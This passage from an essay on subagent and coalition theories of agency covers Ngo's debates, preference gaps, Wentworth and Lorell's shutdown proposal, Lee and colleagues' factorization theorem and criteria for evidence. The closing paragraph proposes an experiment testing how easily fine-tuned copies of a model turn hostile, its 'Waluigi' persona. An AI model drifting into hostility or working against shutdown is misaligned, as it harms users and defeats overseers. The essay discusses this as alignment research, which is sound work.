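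Ngo accepted that the division into subagents ends somewhere, and he expects the smallest agents to be so limited that planning and habit are hard to tell apart. One example is an agent that scores 1 for picking up a cup within a second and −10 for knocking it over. He thinks AIXI becomes relevant only when coalitions and ideal maximizers become alike, which he places well beyond superintelligence. His opponent later decided that the Bayesian approach behind AIXI isn't a complete theory of intelligence, because an agent inside our universe may never have the truth among its hypotheses. The opponent still doubted that coalitions were the right replacement.

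Others reject the idea that one theory can fit every scale. Parts of an animal pass on their genes together or not at all, which gives them more reason to cooperate than separate animals have. Developers likewise train a language model mostly as a single unit. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people can't communicate well enough to share complex values, so those that act as agents mainly try to survive, probably by seeking power. Its examples, such as communist states that turned to nationalism, are slight. But if the conjecture also holds for AIs, a large group of kind AIs wouldn't necessarily act kindly.

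One commenter also raised a safety objection. People want a powerful AI's goals to stay the same as it learns, and the commenter argued that conflict among many imperfect subagents is a poor basis for proving that the goals will. Another replied that a good process for changing values might deserve protection more than the values themselves. Ngo's example of the believer shows why it isn't clear that goals can stay fixed, but someone would still have to specify the process for changing them.

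Wentworth gave up on stable preference gaps but kept subagents as a way to design an AI, as his shutdown proposal with Lorell shows.

### The record so far

By October 2026, work on preference gaps had produced theorems and trained agents, including those in Thornley's gridworld and language-model experiments. Work on coalitions had produced mostly mathematics, such as Critch's shifting weights, Demski's bargaining hypotheses and the logarithmic pools. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper by Lee and colleagues in its 2026 proceedings.

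Lee worked on it as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Ngo is a mentor there and mainly asks his fellows to reach a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. Their recent projects include treating a person's past, present and future selves as players with partly conflicting interests, and describing neural circuits with evolutionary models of selection at several levels. Ngo has also announced a series of workshops. These activities show that people are pursuing the theory, but they are not evidence that it is right.

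Some support for the idea that minds are made of subagents comes from outside the programme. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence is inherently social. They point to findings that advanced AI models internally simulate interactions between several agents, and that this makes the models' reasoning more accurate. But a model can simulate a debate between agents that have no lasting goals or power to block each other.

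### What would count as evidence

Researchers disagree about how much idealized mathematics can help alignment. One sceptic told Kulveit that researchers in economics, politics and psychology use formal models for parts of a system and other tools for the whole, and worried that people in alignment tend to overrate mathematics. Kulveit answered that alignment is unusual because people may have to specify how an AI's values should develop, and a theory would help them do it. Ngo once shared some of the doubt. He associated this kind of theory with agents that have unlimited computing power, so he included it in a course only as a compromise. He became more hopeful once he saw it as the study of ideal interactions between several agents.

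AIXI's defender thinks an ideal is informative if real agents approach it as they improve. Ngo replies that nobody knows what it means to approach an ideal that can't learn new concepts. The same objection applies to his own theory, since he hasn't yet shown how closely real agents resemble his coalitions.

Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their framework factors into any number of distinct subagents, so finding subagents in a model's probabilities doesn't distinguish that model from others. Requiring every subagent to gain rules out some cases, but the components still needn't match anything identifiable inside the network. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a stricter test that Ngo suggested, under which a part counts as a subagent only if it understands its place in the wider world and uses that understanding to pursue its purposes. Most components in the paper's theorems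 wouldn't have to pass this test.

One commenter proposed the more practical standard of comparing theories of agency by how well they help people reason about safety, since the theories are flexible enough to explain almost anything. Researchers could try this with the Waluigi theorem by training copies of a model to be more helpful, penalizing some copies more heavily for drifting from their original behaviour, and measuring how easily each one turns hostile. Among copies whose helpful persona grows equally strong, those allowed to drift least should tend to have the strongest Waluigis if the theorem describes real models.
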